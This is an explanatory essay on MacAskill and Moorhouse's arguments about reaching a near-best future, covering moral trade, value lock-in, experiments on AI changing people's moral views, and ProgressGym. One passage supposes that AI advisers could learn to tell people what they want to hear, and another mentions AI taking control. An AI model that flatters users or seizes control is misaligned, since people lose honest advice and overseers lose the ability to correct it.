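MacAskill and Moorhouse think that if moral realism is false, morality will be closer to what each person already wants, but people will want different things. They focus on subjectivism, the view that the better outcome is the one a person prefers, or would prefer after ideal reflection. Two people could both decide to create as much happiness as possible and still disagree about which experiences are happiest and what kind of brain or computer should have them. If subjectivism is true, no independent fact could settle their disagreement. The two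 people might also reflect in different ways, for example if one trusts her intuitions and the other prefers simple theories.

Some commenters replied that they expect that, after reflection, they would want other people to get what those people want. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a six-year-old who is sure he and a classmate will be best friends forever. The comparison is a little unfair, because people can learn to tolerate one another without staying alike. But tolerance might not be enough for a mostly-great future if each person thinks the others are wasting most of what they have.

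*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a blog post about the series the essay belongs to, objects that the argument assumes people find moral truth by reflecting. The objection is serious if Anderson is right that powerful people learn mainly when those they harm challenge them. For example, a planter could reflect for years with an excellent AI adviser without ever hearing from a slave.

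### Could better advice or more wealth be enough?

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligent advisers to help with moral progress. Many moral disagreements are partly about facts, such as what would happen if a country legalised euthanasia, and AI could settle some of them. It could also point out mistakes in people's reasoning and think of arguments that nobody has considered.

But people choose their advisers. Politicians usually pick advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to achieve an aim, not whether the aim is wrong. Good arguments may also be too unfamiliar to persuade anyone quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine trying to explain the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. In a *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse adds that AI is easier to train in subjects where people agree on the right answers. People often disagree about what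 good moral reasoning looks like, so AI might learn to tell them what they want to hear.

The argument from wealth is that the more people spend on themselves, the less satisfaction they get from each extra dollar. Suppose a woman gets √x units of satisfaction from spending x dollars on herself and 0.025 units from each dollar she gives away. An extra dollar spent on herself gives her about 1/(2√x) units, which falls to 0.025 when x reaches 400. She will therefore spend her first $400 on herself and give away the rest, which is a fifth of her money if she has $500 and more than 99.9 per cent if she has $1 million.

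So even weak generosity could matter a great deal in a very rich world. But some selfish wants may never level off. A person might want to own as many galaxies as possible, or to have as many happy copies of himself as possible. Forethought estimates that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of the roughly $800 billion that their wealth could earn. But billionaires reinvest most of their income, and gifts may make up 20 to 50 per cent of what they spend, so the 6 per cent figure is weaker evidence of selfishness than it seems.

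### Moral trade

MacAskill and Moorhouse think the most likely way to reach a mostly-great future is for a minority to have the right values and trade with everyone else. Their example is a multimillionaire who wants every known Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. Although he has a tiny share of the world's wealth, he can buy most of the coins, because most owners would rather have his money.

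In moral trade, people make exchanges that improve the world by each side's moral standards. Suppose most people want a pleasant and varied civilisation and would be satisfied with the Milky Way, while a small group wants to create as much happiness as possible anywhere. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes the other galaxies within reach, both get nearly everything they want. AI could make such agreements easier to find and enforce.

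The deal fails if the majority wants the other galaxies as well. It may also fail if very few people hold power, because it might be that none of them has the right values, or if a majority bans something that only the minority considers valuable.

Threats are another danger. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture them unless people who do care hand over their property. Suppose people use 1 per cent of all resources to carry out such threats and the other 99 per cent to do good. If harms and benefits count equally, the total is 99 − 1 = 98, compared with 100 if nobody made threats. If harm counts 100 times as much as an equal amount of benefit, the total is 99 − 100 = −1, so the future is worse than nothing.

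A follow-up, Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), is about goods that many people value a little for moral reasons. Suppose a million people each own a galaxy. Each values a galaxy of copies of himself 1,000 times as much as a galaxy of flourishing civilisation, and cares nothing for copies of the others. If they act separately, they all make copies. If they all agree to build civilisations instead, each person gets a million galaxies of civilisation in place of one galaxy of his own copies, which makes him 1,000 times better off by his own standards.

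But each person would do better if the others kept the agreement while he went on copying himself. Forethought finds this problem surprisingly hard to solve with voluntary contracts, and suggests spreading power widely under a government that can tax people to pay for what they agree is valuable. People would have to set up such a government and keep it working, and they might still agree on something worthless or cruel.

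In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 per cent of what it could be. He raised his estimate to nearly 10 per cent because of the arguments for convergence and trade, then lowered it to between 5 and 10 per cent after further analysis. The estimate is a personal judgement and leaves aside the risk of suffering on a vast scale. Moorhouse stresses that even a future worth a tiny fraction of the best possible one could be wonderful compared with the present.

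The researcher Carl Shulman objected that if the future's value is the product of many factors, improving one will still leave the total very low. He thinks much more is at stake if wealth, knowledge and bargaining would lead people to a very good future anyway. The priority would then be to prevent disasters that could stop them, such as a permanent dictatorship.

MacAskill had made a similar argument, but replied that it depends on the number of factors. With five factors at 50 per cent each, the product is about 3 per cent, and perfecting one raises it to about 6 per cent. With a hundred such factors, perfecting one would still leave the product practically zero.

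### How could moral errors become permanent?

A permanent dictatorship is an example of lock-in, where values or institutions become so fixed that later correction is impossible or very unlikely. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, also by MacAskill, predicts that the expected variance in the value of the future, or how widely possible outcomes differ in value, will fall by about a third this century. He attributes most of that fall to causes other than human extinction or AI taking control. These include AI that enforces institutions, concentration of power, people who never die, and the design of new kinds of beings.

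AI could block most of the ways people have corrected moral errors in the past. A government with loyal machine soldiers would not need to fear revolts like those of slaves. An AI could enforce a founder's instructions for centuries, preventing successors from changing course as they did in the past when rulers died. An AI that reads every message could also find reformers before they publish their arguments.

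*Liberalism Forever* (2026) examines whether the usual arguments for liberal institutions will still hold in a world transformed by AI. One of these arguments is that democracy lets a government make credible commitments to its people, which makes revolution less likely. Rulers who couldn't be overthrown would have much less reason to make such commitments.

Well-meaning people, as well as cruel rulers, could lock in bad values. If people in 1700 had been able to make their laws permanent, many would have kept slavery because they sincerely believed it was natural. Some of our own convictions may be just as wrong.

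*MacAskill on Value Lock-In* replies that even a power that dominated the Earth would have to compete with alien civilisations in roughly a billion years, so its values would not last for ever, though they could still prevail until then. The post also points out that MacAskill wanted a central power strong enough to halt change for a while and limit competition between values. Such a power could itself lock in values.

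*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* expresses doubt that we can tell whether particular lasting changes would be good or bad. For example, people who lived forever might entrench their prejudices, or they might learn from their mistakes and become much wiser. But if we can't tell, we have reason to prefer changes that later generations could reverse.

### Can AI change people's moral views?

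Values could also become fixed more gradually, if millions of people discussed moral questions with AI systems that all gave similar answers. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether such conversations change people's views. They made two versions of GPT-4o, one that argued that some acts are wrong whatever their results and one that judged acts by their consequences for everyone.

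In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the two versions and judged it again. A harmful act would bring a greater benefit in only half of the dilemmas. By comparing the answers, the researchers could measure separately how much each person cared about rules and about results.

People moved towards the views of the version they had talked to. Immediately afterwards, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their concern for rules and 0.98 in their concern for results. Two weeks later, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73.

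The second experiment, with 274 Americans, included a group that did not talk to an AI. Afterwards, everyone considered 11 policies that the AI had not been programmed to discuss, such as compulsory vaccination and legal euthanasia. Lyu and colleagues estimate that the rule-based version, by making people more concerned about rules, made them less willing to vote for each of the 11. They found no such effect for the other version. These estimates depend on a statistical model of how people's moral views affect their votes, so they are less reliable than the direct comparisons between groups.

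People in the first experiment discussed and judged the same dilemmas, so some may have remembered their answers. Ordinary chatbots also don't usually argue for one moral theory throughout a conversation. Still, the results suggest that AI can change people's moral views for at least two weeks. The method doesn't ensure that the change is an improvement, since the AI moved people in opposite directions depending on what the researchers had told it to argue.

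### Keeping values open to improvement

MacAskill wants people to aim first for what he calls "viatopia". In Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, he describes it as a stage from which society is likely to reach a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future would be like. He compares aiming for it to giving a good education to a teenager who doesn't yet know what she wants to do. He and the philosopher Toby Ord earlier proposed one version, the "long reflection", in which humanity makes itself safe from catastrophe and then debates what a good society would be.

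This partly answers a reader in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* who objected to the essay's comparison of a near-best future to an island that a ship is trying to reach. Since MacAskill and Moorhouse think the ship will probably miss the island, the reader would rather improve the ship, so that society reliably moves to a better state. The two aims overlap, because free debate and fair institutions would help with both. They diverge if someone wants to accept a permanent arrangement that is good but far from the best.

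In *Optimization and its Discontents*, the Cosmos Institute, which trains people who build technology, criticises a later theory of MacAskill's. It doubts that debate among theorists is the right way to find better values. Following John Stuart Mill, it argues that people discover what is worth wanting by trying different ways of life, so keeping values open means leaving people free to experiment. But animals and digital minds would still depend on others to notice when an experiment was hurting them.

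AI developers can also try to leave room for an AI's ethics to improve. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic says it does not want Claude's ethics to be limited by the company's mistakes or those of its time. If Claude comes to understand moral questions better than people do, Anthropic hopes it will help them understand more through legitimate discussion and argument. But the company wants Claude to behave in conventional ways by default, and for now to put human oversight ahead of its other values, because flawed training could have given it bad values.

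This protects people from an AI that is confident and wrong, but it also means that if the AI is right, nothing will improve until people listen. Experiments by Lyu and colleagues suggest that people may be persuaded whether or not the AI is right.

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to build moral change into AI training. They worried that AI trained on present-day preferences would reinforce present-day errors. They trained 18 language models, two for each of nine centuries, on 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022, so that each model could stand in for people of its century. They used a questionnaire to score each model's values on 19 scales.

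They then set three tasks for methods of training an AI. In the first, the AI had to keep up with values as they changed from century to century. In the second, it had to predict the values of later centuries. In the third, the AI and the simulated people influenced each other, and the researchers measured whether this brought the people closer to later values or held them back.

One method retrained the AI on each century's preferences, and another extended past trends into the future. If support for a practice fell from 60 to 50 per cent in a century, for example, the simplest forecast for the next century would be 40 per cent. Retraining did better in some comparisons and a more complex way of extending the trends did better in others, while the simplest forecasts generally did worse. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory.

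The simulated people were also unconvincing. The texts were mostly in English, and the researchers found that their models could reflect historical trends in values only to a limited extent. They made the models by further training Llama 3, a modern system, so even the thirteenth-century model started with modern ideas.

A more basic problem is that the scoring treats later values as better. Qiu and colleagues deliberately made no assumption about which direction is progress, so an AI could do well by predicting a change for the worse. Someone who extended the trend in the Atlantic slave trade from 1500 to 1750 would have forecast more slavery. Qiu and colleagues also mention having AI help people reason about moral philosophy, but people would still have to judge whether the AI's reasoning was good.
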